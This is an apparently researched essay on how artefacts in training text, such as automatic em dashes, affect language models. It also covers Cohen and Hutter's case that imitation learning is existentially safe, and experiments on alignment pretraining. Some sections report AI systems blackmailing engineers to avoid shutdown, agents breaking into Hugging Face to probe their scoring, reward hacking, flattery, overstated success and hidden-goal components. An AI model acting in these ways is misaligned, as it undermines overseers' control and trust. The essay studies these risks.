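| Hands under a blanket | A keyboard without a dash key | No |
| Eye contact and "Look!" | A style guide or a teacher's correction | Yes, in some texts |
| A transparent box | The published code of the conversion software | Yes, but not alongside the converted text |

In text, people apologise for typos and editors mark quoted errors with "sic", but only when they notice the error. A conversion that nobody notices leaves no such sign. Evidence of teaching survives much better than evidence of accident, because style guides are themselves text. A model that learns from web pages therefore gets plenty of the evidence that made the children protest and very little of the evidence that stopped them.

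In the transparent-box experiment, children copied useless steps even though they could see how the box worked. A language model may well have trained on the source code that turns hyphens into dashes, but the experiment suggests that this might not stop it from treating the dashes as a human norm.

### Typewriters and two spaces

Many typographic rules began as workarounds. Typewriters had no dash key, so typists struck the hyphen twice. In a comment on Shady Characters' *The dash for AI*, Dick Margulis distinguishes the dash, a punctuation mark, from the ways of showing it, such as two typewritten hyphens, a pencil line or an em dash. He writes that in a well-run publishing house, the editor makes sure each sentence has the dashes it needs, and the compositor, who sets the type, gives them the form the publisher has specified.

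People kept using the double hyphen after they stopped using the typewriters that made it necessary. Word kept it as the way to type a dash, and people came to rely on it, as the complaint about the iOS 11 test version showed. This looks very much like one of Lewis's conventions. Three hyphens would have worked just as well, but people had learned to expect two, and expected other people's software to support that.

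Typists learned to put two spaces after a full stop, and the habit became a rule before falling out of favour. The usual explanation is that typewriters gave every character the same width, so a sentence needed a larger gap to stand out, although printers had used wide gaps long before typewriters. Typing teachers enforced the rule, and many of their pupils still defend it. Most style guides now ask for one space, and in 2020 Microsoft Word began to mark two as an error. Even when people type two spaces on the web, browsers display a run of ordinary spaces as one, so a program that extracts the displayed text gets a single space. A model trained on such text would therefore be exposed to arguments for two spaces but hardly any examples of their use.

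The WordPress blogger from the standard example went through a similar change alone, from disliking the automatic dashes to preferring them, and later let two other publishing programs do the same conversion. By then the preference was real, even though a programmer's decision had caused it, just as a norm that starts by accident is still a norm if people hold it.

This both supports the objection and limits it. Whether people hold a norm depends on which people and when. A model that treated all of the blogger's dashes as evidence of taste would be right about 2005 but wrong about 2003. The blogger's taste also isn't evidence that everyone else whose software does the same thing shares it.

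### Is leaving a default on the same as endorsing it?

Writers who never say what they think of automatic dashes and never switch them off have arguably accepted them, since they can see the finished page and Word lets them undo a conversion with two keys. On Margulis's view there is hardly anything to accept, because a person who types two hyphens has already chosen a dash, and the software only does the compositor's job. Shady Characters seems to take the same view, and lists Bluesky's failure to convert a "well-intentioned double-hyphen" among the reasons people's posts look unrefined.

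People often leave automatic punctuation conversion on for reasons other than approval. Many don't know they can turn it off, and others don't bother to look for the setting. WordPress.com users can't turn it off. A writer may also approve of one conversion but not another bundled with it, such as the one that produces the backwards apostrophe in `'Twas`.

Both arguments come down to how often people who dislike a default get rid of it. Let $a$ be the share of writers who approve of the conversion, and suppose that all of them leave it on. Let $d$ be the chance that a writer who disapproves switches it off. Among the writers who have left it on, the share who approve is then

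$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)(1-d)}.$$

Suppose that half of all writers approve of the conversion. If nine in ten of those who disapprove would switch it off ($d = 0.9$), then 91% of the writers who leave it on approve of it, so leaving it on is good evidence of endorsement. If only one in twenty would, the figure is 51%, and on WordPress.com, where $d$ is zero, it is 50%. In those two cases, the dashes are almost no evidence of what the writers want.

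Leaving a default on amounts to endorsement only if people notice it and can easily change it. Writers who use dashes a lot probably do endorse Word's automatic dashes by leaving them on, because they see the change as they type. Blogging software changes the text only on publication, which is easier to miss.

### Dashes in medical preprints

Chatbots are now a much larger source of dashes that people might come to like. Czuma's count of em dashes in medRxiv preprints is the most careful test so far of whether human writing has changed. He took the first versions of 69,632 preprints, covering every one from 2020 to 2025 with a Discussion section of at least 500 characters, and recorded whether that section contained an em dash. He chose the Discussion because authors interpret and persuade there. He registered his plan before running the main analysis.

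The share with an em dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 11.58% afterwards, but the yearly figures are more informative.

| Year | Preprints | With an em dash in the Discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 12,061 | 4.00% |
| 2021 | 11,367 | 4.61% |
| 2022 | 9,681 | 4.00% |
| 2023 | 10,281 | 4.42% |
| 2024 | 12,097 | 8.03% |
| 2025 | 14,145 | 20.30% |

Em dash use changed little in the year after ChatGPT's release. Czuma suggests that doctors and scientists were slow to adopt the new tools and that the tools improved. Part of the delay may have a simpler explanation. As Goedecke noted, the first ChatGPT used few em dashes, and GPT-4o, which used many more, came out only in May 2024. Authors could have relied on chatbots throughout 2023 without using more em dashes.

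Two placebo tests check for a rise where chatbots should not have caused one. One uses only preprints from before ChatGPT and treats 30 June 2021 as the cutoff. If em dashes had already been slowly becoming more common, preprints after that date should have had more of them. The difference was 0.13 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. This is good evidence against a long-running trend, though not against a fashion that began in 2024.

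The other test uses acknowledgements and data availability statements, which authors have little reason to polish. Em dashes in acknowledgements rose by only 0.24 percentage points, which Czuma finds reassuring, but that is a doubling, compared with a 2.7-fold rise in Discussion sections. Acknowledgements are short and formulaic and had few dashes to begin with, so even a cause that multiplied dashes everywhere would have produced only a small rise there in percentage points, which weakens the test. A comparison within papers is better, and shows that em dashes increased more in the Discussion than in the Results, whereas a change in word processors would presumably have affected both equally.

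Vocabulary provides similar evidence. The share of abstracts with at least one of eight words that other researchers had linked to chatbots, such as "underscore" and "delve", rose from 1.97% to 7.52%. Chatbots seem very likely to have caused most of the change on medRxiv.

### Pasted or picked up?

A chatbot's dash can get into a preprint in several ways. The author may paste in a paragraph the chatbot wrote, or ask it to tidy a draft. Or the author may have read so much chatbot prose that a dash now feels natural, and type one unaided. Only the last is a change in how people write, but the dash looks the same in every case.

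Czuma comes closest to separating AI use from real adoption by human writers, in an extra analysis that he added after registering his plan. In 2025, 3.61% of the preprints declared that their authors had used AI in preparing the manuscript, and 32.1% of those had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 19.9% of the rest. Papers without a declaration make up nearly the whole collection, and the share of them with an em dash has also risen, from about 4% to about 20%. Either a great many authors use chatbots without saying so, or authors who don't use them have started to write more like them. Declaring is voluntary, so the first explanation is quite plausible. Another 57 papers stated that their authors had not used AI, and 24.6% of those had an em dash. That would suggest real adoption if one could trust the statements, but with so few papers the true share could be between 15% and 37%.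 The program that found the declarations also made mistakes, and about a fifth of those it flagged were not real declarations.

In newsletters, too, it is hard to tell whether writers have adopted a new habit or are using AI to write. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, counted em dashes in 1,276 essays from leading Substack publications and found that the rate had risen nearly sixfold since before ChatGPT, to almost five per 1,000 words in early 2026. Either explanation could account for the rise, because professional essayists have the skill to adopt a new mannerism and a motive to save time.

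Speech partly avoids the problem, because nobody can paste text into a conversation. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions and found that speakers' use of words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", began to climb after its release. Some speakers were doubtless reading from scripts that a chatbot had helped to write, but the study is still better evidence of adoption than anything in print. It can't show whether people have adopted dashes, because dashes aren't pronounced.

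OpenAI may have accidentally set up a more direct test, because its recent models use far fewer em dashes than GPT-4.1 did. As authors move to the newer models, the dashes in their papers should decline if they were mostly pasting, but stay if they had picked up the habit themselves. On medRxiv the share was 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025 and 20.89% in the first four months of 2026. It is too early to conclude much from this small drop, since authors spend months on a paper and other companies' models still used plenty of dashes. The figures could be more informative by 2027.

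### Writers who have given up the dash

Some writers may be picking up the em dash from chatbots, but others have stopped using it. A podcast clip that spread widely in 2025 called it the "ChatGPT hyphen", and complaints followed on LinkedIn, Reddit and Instagram. Shady Characters collected the complaints and found many opinions about chatbots' dashes but very little measurement. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have stopped using the em dash.

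Two products from May 2025 were made for people who want to avoid the em dash. Cocogun, an Australian advertising agency, invented the "am dash", a wavy line that AI was supposed to be unable to use. It needs a special font that draws the line whenever someone types "am-". When Shady Characters asked Google's Gemini to write "am-" in place of a dash, it did so at once. The entrepreneur Lior Grossman built noemdash.com after ChatGPT kept using em dashes despite his repeated instructions to use hyphens. His site replaces em dashes with spaced hyphens and strips out semicolons and curly quotation marks.

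The rule against em dashes is a much clearer case of a norm than the habit of using them was. People criticise those who break it, as Bryan Vance found on Reddit. A writer who likes the mark but drops it for fear of such accusations does so because of what she believes others expect, which is close to Bicchieri's account of a social norm. The blog Shady Characters argues that the rule is misguided because an em dash mostly shows that somebody cared about the text. It also insists that typography has only conventions and no rules, yet describes curly quotation marks as "more correct".

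Avoiding em dashes also changes the written record. In newly collected text, writers who used them for decades and stopped in 2025 now look like people who never liked them. Some of their edits won't reach the published page. noemdash.com replaces each em dash with a spaced hyphen, which Word and WordPress can turn into an en dash and Willison's blog would turn back into an em dash.

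## Is imitating people safe if the record misrepresents them?

Gaps and distortions in the record are harmless when they only produce an unwanted dash, but they would matter more if developers relied on imitation to keep a very powerful system safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a highly advanced imitator of people would be very unlikely to take control of humanity and then cause its extinction or let it happen.

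Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they had it. A system that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, but an advanced imitator is, by assumption, good at imitating people. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe has to explain how training that pushes so hard towards human behaviour could produce something so unlike it.

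The claim doesn't cover fraud, cruelty or bad advice, since people produce plenty of each. It also leaves out systems that learn from rewards to plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent, rather than as human, as possible. Cohen and Hutter think those systems could well cause human extinction, and they want regulators to treat them differently from systems that imitate people.

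They then answer six objections, all about how an imitator might go wrong internally. None is about whether the text it learns from records people accurately.

### What the argument needs from the record

Good imitation does limit bad behaviour, and the limit is easy to calculate. Let $D$ be the amount by which a model's average loss on a whole answer exceeds the lowest possible loss. If some kind of behaviour never occurs in the record, the model's average probability of producing it is at most

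$$1-e^{-D}.$$

An excess of 0.01 allows a probability of up to about 1%. A system that gives millions of answers therefore has to imitate extremely well. The limit also holds only for situations like those in the record.

More importantly for artefacts, the formula compares the model with the record, whereas Cohen and Hutter's argument is about people. The record matches people's behaviour only if it contains nothing that people would never do. How much a mismatch matters depends on the artefact.

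Character substitutions like those made by `wptexturize` don't affect whether imitating people is safe, because they don't change the actions a text describes. Overusing bold text or "delve" is also harmless in this respect, because odd mannerisms don't lead people to seize power.

Selection does more damage. Gordon and Van Durme found that murders get far more attention in print than breathing does, so a model could learn that people are more violent than they are. But selection only changes how common things look. It can't overrepresent records of someone taking control of humanity, because there are none.

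People have written stories about murderous computers. Their writers invented the computers deliberately, so the stories aren't artefacts, but a data pipeline that strips off the cover and title page may leave little to distinguish them from reports. One of the six objections, which Cohen and Hutter take from the writer Gwern Branwen, is that an imitator might continue its own recent output as if it were the start of a story about a superintelligent AI. They reply that the human author of such a story wouldn't know how to take over the world, so the story couldn't contain a plan that works.

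That reply seems right about world domination, but it doesn't apply to smaller crimes, because a novelist can write a blackmail letter that would work in real life.

The premise is weakest where people didn't write the text. Chatbots wrote some of the text that newer models learn from. For example, OpenAI found its models' mentions of goblins in later training examples. Suppose a developer rewards one model for passing tests, the model learns to cheat, and the developer then trains a second model to copy its answers. The second model learns to cheat purely by imitation. A model trained on another model's output can therefore learn to do things no human has ever done.

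### Predicting a text and writing one

Some AI safety researchers object to calling language models imitators. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, which can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, and one line reads "7,387, 83, 89". Whoever made the list could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that processes text from left to right has to factorise 7,387 to predict the rest of the line. Scientists writing a paper can look at their results, but a model has to predict them from the methods. A model also predicts best if it can anticipate which mistakes a particular writer will make, though the writer makes them without trying.

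On this view, the best predictor would represent whatever caused the text, which includes the writer's thoughts but also the laboratory, the weather and the software. Human ability therefore doesn't limit what a model could learn from prediction, and a model might predict well by thinking quite unlike a person.

Critics accept that there is no ceiling but dispute the reasoning. One reply is that the loss determines what *would* improve a model's score, which is a poor guide to what the model learns. Some people try hard to predict lottery numbers, but their effort is not evidence that they can. Because a model's capacity is limited, it will tend to learn what is useful and easy to learn. Predicting a person's random slips would be extremely hard and would barely improve the score. The easiest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to copy the process that led to them, which looks a lot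 like imitation.

Another reply is that human brains also constantly predict what the senses will deliver, and that task has no upper limit of difficulty either. Saying that prediction is harder than being human therefore compares a task with a level of performance. Defenders answer that the argument was only meant to refute the common idea that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it, which both sides agree is mistaken.

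A third reply distinguishes the model from the text generated with it. The model only assigns probabilities, but a program uses them to generate text in the manner of whatever character the opening suggested. Cohen and Hutter could accept that a language model is a predictor and still point out that the generated text is what reaches the world, and that it resembles the human text in the record.

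Limited capacity makes a model more likely to learn the channel that produces artefacts, because punctuation software follows a few fixed rules and its effects take little capacity to predict. A model that has learned that one blogging program curls the apostrophe in `'Twas` backwards will predict that program's pages better than a model that has learned only correct typography.

But a model that has learned the rule has no reason to leave its effects out of what it writes. In world B, from the earlier example of the converting website, writers typed an em dash at only 2% of sentence breaks, and the software raised that to 20%. A model that matches the published pages has a loss of about 0.50. A model that undid the conversion and wrote what people had typed would have a loss of

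$$-0.2\ln 0.02-0.8\ln 0.8\approx 0.96.$$

Training would therefore push it back towards the published dashes. A predictor could represent WordPress perfectly and still reproduce everything WordPress does.

### Could an imitator contain a planner?

A model that predicts people who make plans has to compute something like those plans. Several objections that Cohen and Hutter answer start from this premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risk of extinction from AI, argues that a system that can simulate a person's reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way. The worry is that this part of the system would identify controlling people as the best means to most ends.

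Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. If part of the imitator works out which keystrokes would get some computers manufactured, by sending emails and paying from a bank account, the result is a set of values in a computer's memory. No factory receives an order unless something else types those keystrokes. The imitator also needs to plan only as people ordinarily do, which is fairly well and a bit lazily.

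A more elaborate objection adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, originally about systems that learn from rewards. A part of the network with goals of its own might imitate people throughout training, so that training does not change it, and then pursue those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this part would only approve the output of another part that does the imitating. A component that approved everything would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the part with its own goals. They are less sure of this than of their other arguments because it depends on how developers design the network.

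In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worries that a model trained to imitate people could be dangerous even if it isn't scheming. A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should closely approximate the process behind them, which involves planning. But the approximation won't be exact, so the model might plan differently from a human in a dangerous way. For example, a person may plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, and the model may learn a version without the limit.

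A shopkeeper who never plans more than a month ahead might make the same recorded decisions as one who plans with no time limit. The records would then fit both descriptions, and the planner with no limit may even be slightly simpler to describe. The two would act differently only in a new situation where the distant future matters. This is a mild case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

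Krueger is far from certain that the problem is serious. He says that a rough approximation may be good enough, that its errors may be harmless, and that developers could choose models that are bad at representing planners. He also says that the model may arrive at a very different process from the person's if the person knows things that explain the decision and the model never sees them. This could happen when the record omits those things.

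Cohen and Hutter answer that a system capable of taking over the world should be able to tell a human plan from an optimal one. A predictor has to fit all of its data, and a theory that people plan like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few would be strangely complicated. Even very thorough human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, is easy to distinguish from a plan that starts with taking over the world as a precaution.

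Artefacts of text production support Krueger's argument a little. Published solutions leave out the failed attempts, so people's recorded plans look more direct than the real ones, and a model that learned from them might infer a more single-minded planner than any actual person. But a mathematician who never makes a failed attempt is still very different from one who seizes the world's computers to finish a proof. Cohen and Hutter seem to have the stronger argument, as long as the system is only an imitator.

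### How much of training is still imitation?

Imitation is only part of how current chatbots are trained. Each way of scoring a model during training tends to produce its own kind of misbehaviour, as the table roughly outlines.

| Method of training | What improves the score | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and sample answers | Predicting the next token | Any vice found in the text | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife in 2023 |
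| People's ratings | An answer that people prefer | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Automatic checks | Passing a test, such as whether code runs | Passing the test by any means | OpenAI's agents breaking into the website Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Another model's ratings | An answer that convinces the grader | Making poor work look good | Chatbots overstating their success at hard tasks |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the agents' evaluation scored them, an aim quite unlike anything in the first row.

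The rows overlap. Human and model graders may reward much the same tricks. The first row explains the *kind* of thing Bing's chatbot did, since people do get jealous and pick fights, but not why it was so much worse than other chatbots of the same period. Artefacts also occur in more than one row, with Whisper's subtitle credits in the first and raters' weakness for bold text in the second.

Until about the middle of 2024, chatbots got most of their abilities from imitation. Then companies began to train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, and they have relied on rewards more and more since. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining typically still accounts for most of the computing and data used to train a modern model, though companies rarely publish the exact split. A current chatbot therefore falls between Cohen and Hutter's two categories.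 Most of its training data is text it learns to imitate, but rewards shape how it handles difficult tasks, and Cohen and Hutter's reassurance doesn't cover the effect of those rewards.

### Text about badly behaved machines

The best experiments on whether skewed text affects a model's conduct study text about AI. Science fiction and safety research are full of machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Writers chose to describe such machines, but no one chose what share of all the machines in print would be dangerous, just as no one chose what share of the bananas in print would be green.

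In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe an earlier study by the company in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (The Next Web, 2026). The company also said that its post-training at the time made the blackmail neither worse nor better (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

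Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a summary of the same work, reports that stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow improved the model's conduct on very different tests. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that bad stories had done harm, since good stories might help either way.

Tice and colleagues tested the cause directly by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens. The models differed in what they read about AI:

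- *Unfiltered* got ordinary web text.
- *Filtered* got the same text after a word filter had removed most discussion of AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents.
- *Misalignment upsampled* got ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs do what their developers would not want.
- *Alignment upsampled* got ordinary text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

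The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its own successor and must choose between making the new system follow its developers' goals and secretly preserving its own. The researchers drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts, and wrote the invented documents around the same scenarios. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no documents for them. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

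| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% |

The large effect of good examples carried over to the textbook questions, but the small effect of bad examples did not. The difference between filtered and unfiltered text suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but the difference may also arise because a model trained on almost no text about AI does not recognise what makes the bad choice tempting.

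All four models then had the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time and the unfiltered one 34%. The model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered one, which counts against the idea that reading about bad AIs makes a finished chatbot bad. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

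In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the invented documents matched the test questions. There were nearly 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question. The results on the textbook questions are partial evidence against this, though those questions had the same format and covered similar dangers. Another commenter thought the main danger is that any system with firm goals can achieve them better with more power, whether or not it has read stories about robot uprisings.

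The size of the harmful effect is also uncertain because the researchers could afford only one training run of each kind. In an earlier draft, posted online as *Alignment Pretraining*, the bad examples raised the rate of bad choices from 41% to 61%, and the model trained on them was still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. The size of the first result and the direction of the second changed when the team revised the experiment. The team also claimed in the draft that further harmless training brought the original tendencies back. They withdrew this claim, and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves", after a larger test failed to confirm it.

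### Do the effects last?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same invented documents on a much more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained with rewards on mathematics and programming, without safety training.

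On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. The difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations, and on tasks where the models acted on their own there was no significant difference on average. One exception was a blackmail scenario, where the copy trained on documents about good AIs did better, which fits Anthropic's theory. But the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. OpenAI tested only one collection of documents and may have used too few documents.

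A more controlled experiment suggests why such effects fade. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) had models of up to 110 billion parameters choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. One model was first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on text about dispatchers who pick the cheapest ship. Both were then trained on the same 8,192 examples of the task, in which the fair choice was also the cheapest.

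When the models later had to choose between following the charter and taking the cheapest ship, the first followed the charter 90% of the time and the second took the cheapest ship 92% of the time. So the text they had read shaped their behaviour when the examples fit either motive. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other motive. After that, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second took the cheapest ship 46% of the time. Yet in conversation the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

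A slant learned from artefacts in pretraining text may not survive clear examples of better behaviour. But a very small number of bad examples in post-training can outweigh a huge quantity of good text, so annotators' mistakes may matter more per word than anything on the web. The ships are fictional, and Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may differ from those that AI companies use.

### Text that misrepresents users

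Training text about *people* bears more directly on Cohen and Hutter's premise. AI companies publish reports on how customers use chatbots, with separate reports on fraud and other misuse, and later models may train on them. The misuse reports are unlikely to mention people who use a chatbot for ordinary tasks, such as rescheduling a dentist's appointment.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, deliberately exaggerated this sort of slant. They took 1,625 realistic situations in which people use chatbots and had another model write four sets of documents about them. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives. Users mostly wanted to help others in one set and to exploit others in another. In the remaining two, they were legitimately ambitious or just wanted to finish the task. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-32B on each set.

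The copy that had read about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a trust game, the models could send part of $10 to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return some of it or keep it all. The same copy sent 8 cents when told that the other player had exploited ten earlier partners. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the returns, so its suspicion applied to people in particular.

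In a third test, groups of five models shared a resource that would last if no model took too much. The resource ran out early in all 15 groups that included one hostile copy. It lasted the full year in 14 of 15 groups that instead included a copy trained on documents about helpful users. Documents about misbehaving AIs did not produce the same pattern, so the way documents portray users seems to have a separate effect. Beliefs changed even when the hostile documents made up only 1% of the training tokens.

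Most of the main results, but not all the details, also held for a second model, OLMo. The copies were not consistently suspicious. When it had no information about the other player, even the hostile copy of Qwen sent more than the original model did. Kumar and colleagues added their documents after the models had finished their ordinary training, and the trading-ship experiment suggests that later examples could undo much of the effect. No one has shown that real usage reports, which have a milder slant, make a chatbot distrust its users.

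### From odd punctuation to extinction

| Possible harm, from least to most serious | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| Odd punctuation and overused words | Common in everyday products |
| Invented or garbled content | Whisper's false sentences in real interviews, and chatbots that continue with a microscopy technique that doesn't exist |
| Unfair suspicion of users | Only in experiments that skewed the text on purpose |
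| Harmful acts copied from stories | Blackmail in fictional tests, with the cause still uncertain |
| An imitator that takes control of humanity | Never |

The second row deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a medical condition that Whisper invented ended up in a patient's record, it could hurt the patient without any planning or hostility by the model. Confident guesses about facts that the original writers knew also belong in this row.

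The third and fourth rows describe effects that are plausible but unproven outside the laboratory. Researchers have shown that text can change a model's behaviour, but they used small models or high concentrations of invented documents, and the effects often shrink or vanish when the training or the test is more realistic. The effects are a reasonable concern for a system that acts for users without supervision, but it is too early to claim that they explain how today's chatbots behave.

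The last row is speculation, and people who dismiss it have a good case. No artefact described so far would give an imitator both the ability to take over and a reason to try. The most likely way for a record to provide both is by including text from other machines, because a system trained on rewards could learn strategies that no person has used. The danger would then come from training on rewards, and imitation would only pass it on.

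## What can keep artefacts from being learned as norms?

Developers can change the training text, tell the model how the text came about, or give the model a written rule. These remedies are fairly easy to apply, but somebody must first find the artefact and work out its cause, which is usually harder.

### Converting every dash to one form

The simplest remedy is to *normalise* the text, which means replacing all variants of a mark with one. Before training, a short program could turn every em dash, and every double hyphen used as a dash, into the same character. A blog post would then look the same whether or not WordPress had converted its dashes, and the training data would contain no evidence that one spelling is more proper than the other. Deduplication would also work better, because two copies of an article would no longer differ in their dashes.

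Some developers already prepare text for some of their models with a standard called NFKC, which turns the single ellipsis character back into three full stops but leaves em dashes and curly quotation marks unchanged.

Normalising dashes would also erase the choices of people like Willison and Bryan Vance, who use the em dash on purpose. The developer has to choose which character to keep, and the model will use it everywhere. Keeping the double hyphen will make the model's essays look typewritten, while keeping the em dash will make the original problem worse by removing from the training data every example of two hyphens typed as a dash.

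The program also needs exceptions, because two hyphens introduce an option in many typed computer commands and subtract one from a number in several programming languages. A blunter rule left PubMed's abstracts with plain hyphens, and anyone who has only that version of an abstract can't reliably tell which hyphens used to be dashes.

Normalising text suits artefacts that nobody would defend, such as the backwards apostrophe in `'Twas`. It doesn't change how often people interrupt their sentences or restore anything they left out. The case for it is based on how training works, not on an experiment comparing models trained on normalised and unnormalised versions of the same text.

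### Telling an image model where the crop fell

Developers can preserve deliberate choices in the data by leaving it as it is and telling the model what happened to it. The clearest example comes from *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), which describes a fault in earlier versions of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. When someone asked for a poster of a cat dressed as Napoleon, these versions sometimes cut off the cat's head.

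Podell and colleagues blame the way the training program prepares pictures. Every picture in a batch must be the same size, so the program resizes each one until its shorter side fits, then cuts a square from a random position along the longer side.

Suppose a photograph of a cat is 512 pixels wide and 768 high after resizing, but the model needs squares of 512 by 512. The program that crops it removes 256 rows of pixels, taking anywhere from 0 to 256 of them from the top and the rest from the bottom. If the first 40 rows are background and the head fills the next 160, then 216 of the 257 possible crops remove some or all of the head. A model trained on these squares learns that pictures of cats often look cut off at the top, although no photographer chose to frame them that way.

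In SDXL, the program gives the model the position of the crop along with the picture:

1. It notes the picture's original height and width.
2. It resizes the picture.
3. It picks the crop position at random. For a wide picture, $c_{\text{left}}$ is the number of columns to remove from the left and $c_{\text{top}}$ is 0. For a tall picture, $c_{\text{top}}$ varies and $c_{\text{left}}$ is 0.
4. It cuts out the square.
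5. It trains the model on the square, together with the caption, the original size and the two crop numbers.

The program encodes these numbers as sine and cosine values and adds them to a signal the network already uses. The model can then learn to associate a missing head with a large $c_{\text{top}}$ rather than with cats. When someone asks for a picture, the software sets both numbers to zero.

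Zero doesn't quite mean "uncropped", because a tall picture with $c_{\text{top}}=0$ still loses 256 rows at the bottom. Podell and colleagues justify the setting by saying that large collections mostly show their subjects in the middle. The procedure also helps in a way they don't mention. A picture that is already square always gets two zeros, whereas the tall cat gets them once in 257 times. Even if only 1% of the pictures were square and all the others had the cat's proportions, the share of examples with two zeros that had lost nothing would be

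$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/257}\approx 72\%.$$

The evidence that the crop numbers work consists of sample pictures. SDXL's cats and dragons fit the frame better than those from earlier versions, but SDXL's network is also three times as large. A better demonstration uses the same model and prompt and shows that changing only the crop numbers changes how the subject is cropped. Podell and colleagues don't measure how often the method prevents heads from being cut off.

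SDXL also receives the original size of each training picture, and the SDXL paper reports measurements of the effect. Enlarging small pictures for training makes them blurry, and the model can learn the blur. Discarding every picture with a side under 256 pixels would have removed 39% of the data. The paper compares three models trained on a standard image collection, scored by how far their results were from real pictures, so lower is better. The model trained without the small pictures scored 43.84, the one trained on everything scored 39.76, and the one trained on everything and given the original sizes scored 36.53.

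The method takes almost no extra work, but the developer must record the crop as it happens. It also works unusually well for crops because the program picks the position at random. Apart from the picture's shape, nothing about the cat affects where the cut falls.

### Labelling text with its source

The nearest equivalent for text is to tell the model which website a page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They trained the model to predict the document but not the address. For the last 10% they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

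Gao and colleagues wanted to improve models and did not study artefacts. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after training on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to match theirs. They trained each model only once, though they report that results vary little between runs.

Replacing each address with a meaningless string that was the same for every page of a website left the score unchanged at 56.7%. This is encouraging because it suggests that nobody has to explain to the model what each website does. If one site's pages contain em dashes and never double hyphens, the model could learn that as a fact about the site.

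Someone still has to choose which address to give the model when it writes. The final stage of training, without addresses, teaches the model to write like the average of all the sites, including their converted dashes. Skipping that stage isn't a good alternative, because a model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% without them. Addresses still affect the model's answers after the final stage. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the question came with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it came with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

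Choosing a website also chooses its writers. If $z$ is again what a writer chose to put down and $c$ is now the label for the channel, the model learns

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,p(x\mid z,c).$$

Changing $c$ for crops changes little except the second factor, which describes what the channel does, but for websites it also changes $p(z\mid c)$, which describes who writes there and what they want to say. If a company asked for text from a plain programmers' forum, it would get fewer em dashes, but the text would also read like a programmers' forum. Comparing websites has the same problem, as in the imaginary world C.

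A label naming the publishing software, where the page's code identifies it, would be closer to SDXL's crop coordinates. But WordPress users would still differ from other people in ways besides the software they use.

Labels may also affect which text a model learns most from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts mixed with seven times as much junk. When the junk resembled knowledge, the models stored far fewer of the useful facts, even though each fact appeared as often as it did without the junk. Adding one special symbol to the useful text recovered much of the loss. With the symbol and three times as many repetitions, a model stored as much as it would have without any junk.

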